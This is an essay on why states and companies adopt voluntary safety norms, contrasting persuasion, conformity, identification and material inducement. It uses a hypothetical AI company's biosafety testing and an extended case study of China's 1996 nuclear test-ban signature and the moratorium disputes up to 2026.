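# How states and companies come to adopt voluntary safety norms

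## Persuasion, conformity and identification, and how to tell them apart

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. Under a voluntary safety norm, actors are expected to show restraint or take precautions, but they may decline the norm or drop it later without legal penalty. Governments have accepted such limits on landmines and weapons tests, and companies have accepted them on how they run nuclear plants, make chemicals and release AI models. A treaty also counts if states may stay out of it or withdraw. Researchers in international relations, borrowing from social psychology and the sociology of organisations, have studied for several decades why anyone accepts a limit that nobody can impose. Threats and payments explain some of it, but much of the rest is social. People accept an argument, conform to a group, or copy somebody they want to resemble.

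These causes are hard to tell apart because they can all lead to the same act. Tarnfield, an invented company that trains AI models, starts testing every new model before release to see whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. No law requires the test. A rival published it a year earlier, ran it on its own models and urged the rest of the industry to do the same. That rival is the norm-setter, the actor that first states a norm, or first follows it publicly, and asks others to join.

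Tarnfield might run the test for several different reasons. Its head of research may have thought the test was a stunt, run it on the company's current model to prove the point, and been frightened by the result. She would now keep testing even if every other company stopped. Or perhaps nobody at Tarnfield has a view on the test, but five of its six peers run it, reporters keep a table of who does and who doesn't, and the chief executive is tired of being asked about it. Perhaps the founders have always measured themselves against one rival and copy its safety practices as they copied its interview process, down to the layout of the forms. Or a hospital chain may refuse to sign a large contract without the test results, while parliament considers a bill that would make the test compulsory.

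Tarnfield's press release would read the same in every version. The terms for the four causes are these:

- **Persuasion** is adopting a norm because argument or evidence has changed one's view of what is right or prudent. The head of research is the example.
- **Conformity** is adopting a norm to gain the approval of a group, or avoid its disapproval, without necessarily believing in the norm. The group whose opinion the adopter cares about is its reference group.
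- **Identification** is adopting a norm because an actor one admires, or wants to rank with, follows it.
- **Material inducement** is adopting a norm because of threats, payments, market access or expected regulation.

Any of them can also produce symbolic adoption, where an actor publicly adopts a norm but changes little in practice. For example, Tarnfield might announce the test and then run it carelessly, on only one model in five.

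### Where the distinctions come from

The original version of this distinction comes from social psychology. Kelman's *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) separated three ways a person can accept influence. Compliance means going along because one "hopes to achieve a favourable reaction from another person or group" (quoted by TheoryHub, an online reference on academic theories). Identification means adopting a behaviour because it belongs to a relationship that is part of how one sees oneself. Internalisation means accepting a behaviour because its content fits one's values.

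The article drew on an experiment that later work on states has rarely matched for neatness. In the spring of 1954, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, Kelman played a recorded radio interview to first-year students at a Black college. The guest argued that some private Black colleges should stay all-Black even if the Court struck segregation down. All the students heard the same message, but for some the guest was a man who controlled funds their college depended on, for others a popular student leader, and for others a historian with expert knowledge of the subject. The students then gave their opinions three times: once with their names attached for the guest to see, once anonymously straight afterwards, and once a week or two later in an unrelated setting. Agreement with the man who controlled the funds dropped as soon as the answers were anonymous. Agreement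 with the student leader survived anonymity but faded by the later session, when nothing brought him to mind, while agreement with the historian lasted.

So the three processes look alike at the moment of agreement but lead to different behavior when conditions change. Kelman later said the model was mainly concerned with when social influence produces a temporary, superficial change and when it produces a lasting one that becomes part of a person's beliefs. The experiment concerned single messages to individuals. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes later extending the model to long-term relationships, but students answering questionnaires are still quite different from a foreign ministry.

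The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston applied a similar scheme to states in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001) and in his book *Social States* (2008), which examines Chinese diplomacy. He distinguished mimicking, social influence and persuasion. A newcomer to an institution mimics when it copies what the others do because that is the safe course in an unfamiliar place, before working out whether the behaviour benefits it. Social influence works through praise, status and a sense of belonging, or through shaming and exclusion. It can leave the actor's private opinion unchanged, whereas persuasion changes that opinion.

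The legal scholars Jinks and Goodman (2004) reached a similar scheme in *How to Influence States*, which asked how human rights treaties affect governments. They distinguished coercion, persuasion and acculturation, in which actors adopt the beliefs and habits of the culture around them. They objected that international lawyers thought almost entirely in terms of coercion and persuasion. This mattered in practice, they argued, because the processes call for different institutions. An organisation that offers membership as a reward should exclude governments that behave badly until they improve, but it should admit them if governments change through contact with well-behaved peers.

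Sociologists of organisations had meanwhile asked why companies, hospitals and universities in the same field become so similar. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) identified three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies on which an organisation depends, and includes cultural expectations as well as formal demands. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next. Any of these pressures can lead an organisation to adopt a practice that doesn't make it more efficient.

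The fullest definition of persuasion comes from *Why Comply?* (Checkel 2001), a study of how European governments responded to new norms on citizenship and minority rights. Checkel defines argumentative persuasion as a social process that changes attitudes about cause and effect without overt coercion. He distinguishes it from manipulation, in which a political elite influences a mass public without any real exchange.

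The vocabularies line up only roughly:

| Process | Kelman | Johnston | Jinks and Goodman | DiMaggio and Powell | Checkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Internalisation | Persuasion | Persuasion | Partly normative pressure | Argumentative persuasion, social learning |
| Conformity | Compliance, when the reward is approval | Social influence | Acculturation | Partly coercive, partly normative pressure | Social sanctioning |
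| Identification | Identification | No exact match; mimicking is nearest | Acculturation | Mimetic pressure | Emulation |
| Material inducement | Compliance, when the reward is material | Outside his three processes | Coercion | Coercive pressure | Coercion, material incentives |

A few of these mismatches cause confusion. "Compliance" in Kelman's sense is a motive, while in international relations the word usually means that a state does what a rule requires, for whatever reason. An actor can mimic others without admiring them, as when a nervous newcomer copies whoever is nearby. Scholars also disagree about whether conformity involves calculation. Checkel pointed out that many accounts of shaming by campaigners describe leaders who make ordinary calculations about what they stand to gain or lose, including their reputation. Jinks and Goodman meant something less deliberate. Conformity as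 defined above covers both, so a finding of conformity does not show that an actor had stopped calculating.

### The conditions that favour each process

Checkel drew on experimental and communications research to give five conditions under which argument should change minds. People are more open to argument when they face a new problem, a crisis or a failed policy, and so have reason to look at new information. They are also more open when they are newcomers with few settled beliefs that contradict the message, when the speaker is an authoritative member of a group they belong to or want to join, and when the speaker argues seriously without lecturing or making demands. Finally, argument should work better in private, insulated settings than in politicised ones.

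An economist might reply that the conditions about novelty and newcomers can be explained without any social process. Somebody with weak prior beliefs will move a long way on new evidence, wherever it comes from. If Tarnfield's head of research thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous, and then sees a result four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9 and her estimate rises to about 31%. Checkel accepted part of this. In his view, social processes matter in the other three conditions, which concern who is speaking, how they argue, and where. Even these don't separate the two accounts cleanly, because a calculating listener would also give extra weight to a speaker with a good record. The condition about group membership separates them only when the speaker's standing in the group carries no information about the subject.

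Conformity needs nearly the opposite setting from persuasion. Praise and shame are stronger when more people give them and when each actor's position is on record. Johnston therefore expected large memberships and recorded votes to favour social influence, and small deliberative bodies that work by consensus to favour persuasion. A signing ceremony with forty countries is better at producing conformity than at changing minds. The adopter also has to care about the audience. Status among arms-control diplomats matters a lot to a foreign ministry that wants a reputation for responsibility, but very little to a government that wins support by defying them.

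For identification, the important facts concern the actor being copied. DiMaggio and Powell expected more copying where goals were ambiguous and the link between methods and results was poorly understood, as is the case with most new technologies. In international relations, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) collected related suggestions from other scholars that norms should spread more easily when states seen as successful hold them, and that states that feel insecure about their standing should adopt new norms most eagerly. One example is Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan was more open than Germany to international refugee norms because Japan felt less sure of its position as a political leader.

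Material inducement requires someone who controls a reward or penalty and can check whether the adopter has kept its promise. Without either, the behaviour should lapse, just as the students stopped agreeing with the man who controlled the money once he could no longer see their names.

### The life cycle of a norm

Motives can change as a norm spreads. In the best-known account of how this happens, Finnemore and Sikkink divide a successful norm's development into three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" with strong views about proper conduct try to persuade an initial group of states. One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 determined to protect the wounded and those who treat them. He helped found what became the Red Cross and pressed for the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders who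 regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war.

Once enough states have joined, the norm enters a cascade, in which adoption speeds up as each new adopter makes the next more likely to join. Persuasion matters less at this stage. Finnemore and Sikkink proposed that governments now want to show they belong and to gain legitimacy, which helps them at home as well as abroad. They suggested that leaders also want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. In the final stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without discussing it. For example, few people now debate whether medics should have immunity in war.

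Their main statistical support comes from a study of women's suffrage by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. Twenty states gave women the vote in the 82 years between the American women's rights conference at Seneca Falls in 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The cause seems to have changed too. Before 1930 no country had adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries adopted it without any domestic pressure.

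Twenty states were then about one third of the total, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that norms rarely cascade before about a third of states have adopted them. They added that some states are critical, either because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them or because their moral standing leads others to adopt it. France and Britain were critical to the first Geneva Convention. A cascade doesn't require every critical state, though, and it can leave hold-outs, which are actors that could do what the norm restrains and decline to adopt it.

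Finnemore and Sikkink called the one-third figure tentative, but the figure has become much better known than that caution. They said that nobody had explained why norms tip or could specify in advance when and where one would, so an observer can locate the tipping point only after the cascade has happened. Their two examples, suffrage and the landmine ban, concern states, of which there are many. In an industry of six companies, one third is two companies, which can agree for many different reasons. The idea of a critical actor applies better to such an industry. If the company with the most capable models refuses a safety test, the test may not serve its purpose, however many smaller firms have signed up. Many norms never tip. Finnemore and Sikkink mention the temperance movement, which many suffrage campaigners also organised and which never reached critical mass.

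The life cycle makes it hard to identify a single cause, because states may adopt the same norm for different reasons at different stages. The first ten adopters may have changed their minds, while the last fifty may have wanted to avoid being conspicuous.

### Reading motives from the record

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but governments and companies that follow a norm explain why, and those that break one usually feel obliged to make excuses. Finnemore and Sikkink treat these explanations and excuses as evidence that a norm exists, and they treat whether anyone's behaviour has changed as a separate question.

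To infer motives from what people said, Checkel interviewed eighty-five people involved in the citizenship debates, some of them twice to see whether their accounts changed. He asked them to rank four descriptions of their dealings with other officials: coercion, bargaining, emulation and persuasion. He then compared their answers with press coverage, specialist publications and confidential documents of the Council of Europe, the regional body promoting the norms. His main test was consistency. Someone persuaded by argument should give the same reasons in private as in public. Someone who professes a view without holding it should give different reasons to different audiences, and someone who is copying others should have few reasons to offer in any setting.

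Checkel chose two countries where he expected different results. Germany had well-established institutions and a citizenship law that dated from 1913 and was based on descent, so its officials already held firm beliefs about citizenship. He found that pressure and calculation explained more there, as churches, trade unions and citizens' groups took up the cause of resident foreigners. Persuasion explained more in newly independent Ukraine, which had more centralised institutions and many officials who were new to politics. The contrast fits his conditions about newcomers and settled beliefs. He presented the cases as a check on whether the idea was plausible, since two countries are too few to separate the effects of five conditions.

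Archival documents can be better evidence than interviews, because the people who wrote them were not answering a researcher's questions. The legal historian Brian Simpson used British government files to reconstruct how Britain came to accept the Genocide Convention, the treaty that obliges states to prevent and punish genocide. In 1948 British officials thought the treaty unnecessary, since genocide was already a crime under international law. No other state was so dismissive, and the government's position was "dangerously near unsupportable", according to an internal minute from that June. Shortly before the UN General Assembly voted, the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary by cable that Britain would be in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa if it failed to vote in favour. Britain voted in favour but did not ratify the treaty until April 1970.

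Goodman and Jinks (2005), in *International Law and State Socialization*, took this as a clear case of acculturation. They argued from Simpson's evidence that the officials who worried about status were concerned with which countries Britain would be grouped with, rather than with the merits of the norm against genocide. Alvarez (2005), in *Do States Socialize?*, agreed that embarrassment mattered but doubted that the label explained enough. The files show the Home Office and the Foreign Office obstructing each other, lawyers worrying about extradition, and individuals, including one member of parliament, who refused to let the matter drop. Ratification came only after policy changed under a Labour government. Alvarez suggested that once a history includes all these details, the pure types may be of little use for describing what happened. He also asked how policymakers could use a process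 that needs twenty years.

Goodman and Jinks conceded much of this. They wrote that states as such are not open to socialisation, but individuals are, and somebody has to find out which ones. They still maintained that a case study needs to consider all three mechanisms, because a researcher who looks only for threats and arguments will miss other influences. That seems right, and the 1948 vote and the 1970 ratification should be judged separately. The telegram is strong evidence that conformity influenced the vote, because Shawcross wrote it privately to a colleague and named the reference group. The evidence on the ratification is mixed. Even the telegram isn't evidence of conformity alone, since Shawcross expected "severe and, I think myself, justified criticism", which means he had begun to hold a view on the merits.

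### The objection that adopters would have done it anyway

All of this assumes that adoption changed something. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that often it hasn't. They were answering scholars, most prominently Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had noticed that states keep most of their treaty commitments with very little enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters less than people suppose. Checkel reports that the Chayeses called persuasion the "principal engine" of compliance, and he thought they overstated its role.

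Downs, Rocke and Barsoom offered a simpler explanation for the good compliance record, which is that states mostly sign agreements that require what they would have done anyway. They defined an agreement's depth as the distance between what it requires of a state and what that state would have done without it. Suppose Tarnfield would have tested four of its ten models without any norm. If the norm requires testing four, Tarnfield complies perfectly and the norm has a depth of zero. If it requires testing all ten, the depth is six models, and because each extra test takes time and money, Tarnfield is more tempted to cheat. Deep agreements therefore need enforcement, and good compliance with shallow ones doesn't show otherwise.

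Britain's record on the Genocide Convention fits the objection. As Alvarez remarked, Britain was not trying to keep open the option of committing genocide, so the central prohibition did not require it to change its behaviour. Embarrassment was enough to win Britain's vote for the convention, but the extradition duties and the need for new legislation did require concessions, and they delayed ratification for more than two decades.

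Answering the objection has to begin with a baseline, meaning evidence of what the actor was going to do before the norm came along. Budgets, test schedules, procurement plans and internal forecasts are useful for this. If an adopter cancelled something it had planned and wanted, the norm had depth. A comparison with similar actors that did not adopt can also help, though those that join are often those that have to change little to do so. The baseline must predate the campaign for the norm as well as the signature. If argument changed a government's plans in March and the government signed in June, a researcher who uses its June plans as the baseline will find that it signed up to its existing policy, and will miss the persuasion.

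A shallow norm can also deepen over time. A promise not to do something requires no restraint until the adopter wants to do it. If the technology improves or a rival pulls ahead, and the adopter still holds back, the norm may be influencing its behavior in a way it wasn't at signing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would then look for enforcement, and if they found none, social explanations would become much more credible.

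Self-interest can explain any behaviour if the interest is defined broadly enough, and a weaker version of the objection relies on this. Checkel, borrowing from the political scientist Ian Hurd, replied that a self-interested explanation isn't the default just because one is possible. It has to explain what moved people better than the alternatives do.

### Four questions to put to any case

Four questions help distinguish persuasion, conformity and identification, though no single piece of evidence is enough to identify which one occurred. The answers may differ between two departments of the same government or from one year to the next.

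1. *Did private reasoning change?* If so, persuasion is likely. The best evidence is an internal document, written before adoption, in which somebody gives up an earlier view and says why. Agreement between private and public reasons helps, as does a practice that continues when nobody asks about it. The order of events matters, because people who join for other reasons often talk themselves into believing afterwards.

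2. *Did adoption depend on who was watching?* This is the mark of conformity. Adoptions that cluster just before summits or recorded votes point towards it, and so does care over the parts of a norm that outsiders can check combined with neglect of the parts they can't. The audience needs a closer look, though. If the people watching are also customers or regulators, the adopter may have been thinking of their money or their powers.

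3. *Did adopters follow one particular actor, and drop the norm when it did?* If they did, identification is the natural reading, especially if they copied details that serve no purpose. But the departure of a norm-setter can also carry news. It may have found that the test doesn't work, in which case its followers are responding to evidence. The comparison to make is with the departure of some other actor that knew just as much and that nobody admired.

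4. *Did adoption track rewards and threats?* Here the useful cases are actors that differ in exposure: companies with and without government contracts, states that do and don't depend on the norm-setter for aid or protection. If only the exposed ones adopt, or if adoption lapses when a bill dies in committee, material inducement explains most of it. The absence of any sanction on the record proves little, since a company that expects regulation may adopt a norm early in the hope of avoiding it.

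## China and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all civilian and military nuclear explosions, opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996. China signed that day, the second country to do so after the United States. Nobody could compel it to join, and members may withdraw if they decide that extraordinary events have put their supreme interests at risk. The signature is a central case in Johnston's *Social States*, which examines why Chinese officials between 1980 and 2000 accepted limits on their weapons that did not serve China's material power.

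China gave up more under a test ban than the two largest nuclear powers did. Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). China had tested far less than the United States or the Soviet Union. Weapons designers use test results to make warheads smaller and to check their computer models, so a ban in 1996 would preserve the American and Russian lead. China's arsenal was also small, and even in 2004, Lewis's *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* put its deployed warheads at about 80.

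In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, Gill and Medeiros (2000) describe the treaty as the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its weapons capabilities. China had joined treaties on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica, but none of those limited its arsenal. The test ban was therefore deep in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense. In *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, the disarmament researcher Rebecca Johnson (2013) records that China was still testing once or twice a year during the negotiations. Johnston looked for payments or sanctions that might have offset the loss of testing and found none that did.

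His evidence comes largely from interviews. According to Ambrosetti (2010), a review also titled *Social States*, he conducted more than 120 with Chinese officials and with North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners. He chose China as an extreme case because its leaders had a long tradition of thinking about security in terms of power, many people expected it to become America's main rival, and it had only recently begun to join security institutions. If social pressure worked on China, it should work on governments with less to lose.

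### Learning how the conference worked

Around 1980, China joined the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, which already had established ways of working. Johnston's evidence of mimicking comes from the years that followed. Chinese diplomats learned to prepare working papers as other delegations did, and they gradually replaced political speeches with technical arguments. The foreign ministry built up a group of specialists for this work. As negotiations became faster and more complicated, these specialists took the lead in coordinating policy between ministries, despite rivalry from the army and the nuclear weapons establishment.

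All of this created a group of officials whose work depended on China staying in the negotiations, and who had to be present when other delegations criticised China, though none of it committed China to giving up a weapon. The group kept growing after the test-ban talks ended. Gill and Medeiros report that in 1997 the foreign ministry opened a department for arms control and disarmament under Ambassador Sha Zukang, while the ministry as a whole was shrinking.

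This copying looks more like what DiMaggio and Powell's managers do when they are uncertain than like identification, since Johnston's account doesn't depend on Chinese diplomats admiring any particular delegation.

### The pressure during the test-ban talks

In October 1993, three months before the negotiations opened, China promised to help conclude a treaty no later than 1996. It also wanted time to keep testing. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, lists that wish among the reasons the negotiators could not finish sooner.

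After France finished its last series of six tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had stopped in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France had paused too, and drew much of the criticism of testing when it broke its moratorium in September 1995. In December 1995 China opposed a UN General Assembly resolution urging a halt. Protesters gathered outside Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and the three governments complained formally about damage from Lop Nor, the test site in western China. President Jiang Zemin said in July 1996 that China understood their concerns, but denied there was evidence of harm.

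Chinese negotiators cared most about criticism from outside the West. According to Ambrosetti's summary of Johnston's account, they looked for compromises that would preserve China's image as a responsible great power and spare it international condemnation, especially after non-Western states criticised its tests between 1993 and 1996. On 29 July 1996, after one last test, the government announced a moratorium. In its statement, which Gill and Medeiros quote, it described the decision partly as a response to appeals for a halt from "the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". China had long presented itself to those states as a supporter of disarmament and could not easily dismiss their complaints as Western pressure.

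China's negotiators accepted an end to testing despite the reservations of the military scientists. They had also wanted to keep the right to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, but the final text bans these too. All that remains of China's position is a clause, described in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, that requires a review conference to consider permitting such explosions if any member asks.

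China held firm on two other points until late in the talks. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations* by Zou (1998), a senior colonel who had served on the Chinese delegation, China feared that other states would abuse on-site inspections, and it demanded that every state able to test join before the treaty took legal force. The final text met the second demand by requiring 44 named states, including India, Pakistan and Israel, to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. So China made large concessions on what the treaty prohibits, but helped secure a condition that has kept the treaty from entering into force for thirty years.

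### A landmine agreement accepted and another refused

Johnston's second case of social influence is China's acceptance of a 1996 amendment to Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention regulates weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, and Protocol II covers mines. The amendment tightened the protocol by setting new manufacturing standards to make anti-personnel mines less destructive for civilians.

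As with the test ban, the burden fell on the army, which earned money by selling mines, while the diplomats looked for a compromise that would protect China's image. The repetition strengthens Johnston's argument, since an explanation specific to nuclear testing can't also explain the mines. But the stakes were lower because new standards for mines did not threaten China's nuclear deterrent, so the case shows a willingness to make moderate sacrifices for approval.

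China then refused to join the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether. It also largely resisted international criticism of its human rights record. Johnston discusses both as counter-examples, and Ambrosetti thought this one of the most useful parts of the book. Ambrosetti thinks China refused the treaty because campaigners and like-minded governments had negotiated it outside the forums that most states recognised, and had pressed their case loudly in public. On this reading, the campaigners were not part of China's reference group. But a complete ban also restricts an army more than a design standard does, so comparing China's responses to the two can't separate the influence of the audience from that of the military burden.

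### Where Johnston found persuasion

Johnston's main evidence for persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security body that grew out of the association of Southeast Asian states. He argues that the forum convinced Chinese officials that states in the region could cooperate on security instead of each looking after itself. This fits his expectation about small bodies that work by consensus. The new specialists in Beijing might seem a better example of persuasion, because they spent years with foreign colleagues, and Gill and Medeiros describe a community that was becoming less ideological and more willing to take advice from outsiders.

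Of Johnston's three processes, persuasion has the weakest support here. Ambrosetti points out that Johnston relies on official statements and media coverage, the sources most likely to contain reasons that officials do not hold. He also thinks Johnston has trouble ruling out a simpler motive. China was under pressure from the United States at the time and could use a regional forum to push back.

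The processes are hard to tell apart in the case of the defence white papers that China published in these years. In August 1995 the forum encouraged its members to issue annual statements of defence policy. Three months later China released a 34-page paper on arms control, most of which was already public. Gill and Medeiros attribute the release mainly to concern for China's image, which would make it conformity. Foreign governments praised the paper more warmly than Chinese officials had expected, and Chinese diplomats began asking for a fuller one, which appeared in July 1998, in time for the forum's meeting in Manila. Army officers led the drafting, and Gill and Medeiros suggest that some of them may have come to see openness as useful for security. If so, a practice that China began in response to its peers had started to change officers' beliefs. But in those years China also stopped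 reporting its arms trade to a UN register, in protest at an American entry about Taiwan, so other interests easily outweighed whatever belief in openness had developed.

The specialists may not have changed their views. A ministry that needs arms control negotiators will tend to hire people who already believe in arms control.

### Other explanations for the signature

Sceptics have offered several explanations for the 1996 decision that don't involve a social process. One is that China had finished the tests it needed. The timing supports this, since China chose 1996 as its deadline three years in advance and tested until eight weeks before the signing ceremony. Zou also wrote that China had already established an effective force for self-defence. But Johnston describes an army that still wanted to pursue its nuclear programme, and Gill and Medeiros report deep misgivings among the military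 scientists and real constraints on future modernisation. The scientists' misgivings are hard to explain if they had nothing left to test. China probably delayed the treaty until it had completed the most urgent work, which would explain when it signed better than why it signed.

Computer simulation might have reduced what China lost by giving up tests. Zou said that China would keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing, and *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), a commentary in The Japan Times, assumed that a technical breakthrough must have been in sight. It also mentioned a press report that the United States had offered China simulation technology in return for signing. If the United States delivered the technology, it would be the side payment that Johnston says was missing, but a report of an offer doesn't prove delivery. Simulation also favours the countries that have tested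 most, because the models have to be checked against old test data. It makes the treaty easier for the Chinese military to accept, but doesn't give China a reason to want it.

China might also have signed to improve relations with Washington. Johnston replies that China was firing missiles towards Taiwan in the same period, which was unlikely to placate the United States. Ambrosetti objects that another part of the government may have been responsible for the missiles, or that they may have been aimed at a domestic audience. This is a fair objection to treating China as a single actor, but it doesn't explain why a leadership willing to risk a confrontation over Taiwan would give up nuclear tests to please the same country. The pressure over testing also came from many governments besides the American one.

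The influence of Japan's aid is harder to dismiss. Japan suspended part of its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and in August it froze grants for the rest of the year. Some analysts thought that China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. Japan considered suspending its much larger loans after the test of July 1996 but didn't. After China announced its moratorium and signed the treaty, the two governments opened talks on a new loan package worth about $5.3 billion, and Japan said in March 1997 that it would restore the grants. Money may have influenced the timing of particular tests, and the loans gave China some reason not to provoke Japan further. But China kept testing after it lost the grants, and it held its last test while the loans were at risk. The aid seems to have added to the pressure on China to stop testing, but not enough to have ended the programme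 by itself.

The closest competitor to Johnston's account is also a social explanation. The chapter *Coercive Engagement* agrees that nobody threatened or paid China, but argues that the United States and its allies trapped it by holding it to its public commitment to disarmament, a tactic scholars call rhetorical coercion. Gill and Medeiros similarly write that China had to live up to decades of its own disarmament rhetoric.

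India's behaviour suggests that rhetoric alone isn't enough. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954 (foreword to Johnson 2009, *Unfinished Business*). Yet India blocked the treaty in Geneva, voted against it in the General Assembly, where it passed by 158 votes to 3, and carried out its own tests in 1998. India refused even though its record of public statements was at least as long as China's. But China, unlike India, was one of the five recognised nuclear powers. The other four were all signing, and China wanted to be recognised as a responsible member of the group. Both its public commitments, which probably gave its critics their best argument, and its wish for standing, which made the criticism matter, count as conformity.

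Ambrosetti would go further and question whether reputation and material interest can be separated at all. Officials with good standing abroad can often obtain money and authority at home, and powerful states can organise disapproval that looks spontaneous. The first point applies to the foreign ministry's specialists, whose influence grew along with China's participation. But material interest alone still doesn't explain the signature, because one ministry gained while the army lost, and the leadership had to decide which of them to please.

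### The moratorium since October 2025

The treaty now has 188 signatories, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* attributes the treaty's failure to take legal force more to Chinese stubbornness than to India's. The monitoring network operates anyway, and no signatory has openly tested since signing. In practice, each nuclear power has chosen to keep a moratorium on testing.

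The United States began to cast doubt on the test ban in late October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly by methods that stop short of an explosion. Some observers thought Trump meant explosive tests, and others thought he meant missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not make clear which he meant. Days later, Trump said on television that Russia and China were testing in secret. A Chinese spokeswoman denied the claim and asked Washington to keep its own moratorium (TRT World, *China denies Trump's nuclear claim, urges US to honour test ban*).

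The accusations became more specific in February 2026. At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the US official Thomas DiNanno said that China had carried out tests with yields of up to hundreds of tons and tried to hide them from seismic sensors, according to El Balad's *China denies American accusations of conducting secret nuclear tests*. Later that month his colleague Christopher Yeaw claimed that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion from Lop Nor on 22 June 2020, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. The treaty's monitoring organisation replied that its station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that these data alone could not show what had caused them.

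China called the charge groundless. Its spokeswoman said the United States "harms its own international reputation" by making such accusations, according to TRT World's *China urges US to honour nuclear test moratorium*. China, whose own tests other governments had criticised thirty years earlier, was now criticising the United States for threatening to test. China still addresses much the same audience. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) reports that China still echoes the positions of the Movement, a coalition of mostly developing countries, and regards this as cover for a nuclear build-up. *Holding the line* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, marked the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary by praising its "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

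Nobody outside the two governments has confirmed or refuted the American claim. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States recently detonated conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise the resulting signal. The treaty's on-site inspections would help, but they are unavailable until it enters into force. By failing to ratify it, both countries have helped block the best way for China to clear its name or for the United States to prove its case. Visits to each other's nuclear facilities may offer a less formal route. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* described preliminary talks about such visits in 2026. One source said that the Chinese had raised the idea first and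 that the Americans were willing to discuss test sites as well.

China is giving up more by not testing nuclear weapons than it did in 1996, because a government expanding its arsenal so quickly has more use for tests. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile was in the low 600s through 2024 and will exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030 (Tang, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, 2026). Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they announced no arms-control talks and set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

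### The four questions applied to China

There is little sign that private reasoning changed among the military scientists, whose work the ban restricted. They had misgivings about the decision, and the leadership overrode them partly for the sake of the country's image. Nobody has produced an internal document in which a Chinese official gives up an earlier view of testing because of an argument. The closest substitute is Johnston's interviews. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012) notes that they took place between 1996 and 2001, that all were anonymous, and that Johnston himself acknowledged how difficult it was to research such a secretive subject. Diplomats also had reason to emphasise the international pressures that made their own ministry important. Even so, an official who wanted to flatter China would more naturally have cited its principles, as Zou's published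 account does, than its fear of condemnation.

The evidence is strongest for the view that China's adoption of the norm depended on who was watching. China stopped testing in the final weeks of a public negotiation, when it was the only country still testing, and it named the states whose appeals it was answering. If the American allegations are true, they would strengthen this view, because China would have kept the part of the norm that foreign sensors can check and broken the part that they can't. The seismic record is too uncertain to justify that conclusion yet.

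*Did adopters follow one particular actor?* China didn't follow the United States, which had stopped testing almost four years earlier, and France's return to testing in 1995 didn't give China a lasting excuse to continue. The American threat to resume testing could provide new evidence. The Arms Control Association expects that a US explosion would set off a chain of tests by other countries. But if China joined in, it might only want to keep up with a military rival, so the order of events wouldn't be enough to show that it was following the American example.

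*Did adoption track rewards and threats?* The United States used both to influence China's dealings with Iran in the same decade. It threatened sanctions over missile sales and offered to activate a dormant agreement on civilian nuclear trade. China made pledges in return, but Gill and Medeiros found that it often interpreted them narrowly. For example, after promising in 1988 to stop exporting Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, it helped Iran build its own version. No comparable bargain accompanied the test ban, yet China has not acknowledged a nuclear test since July 1996. Detection may explain part of the difference. Seismologists around the world would notice a large explosion at Lop Nor, while a shipment of machine tools or a visiting engineer is much easier to miss.

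## The ban on anti-personnel landmines

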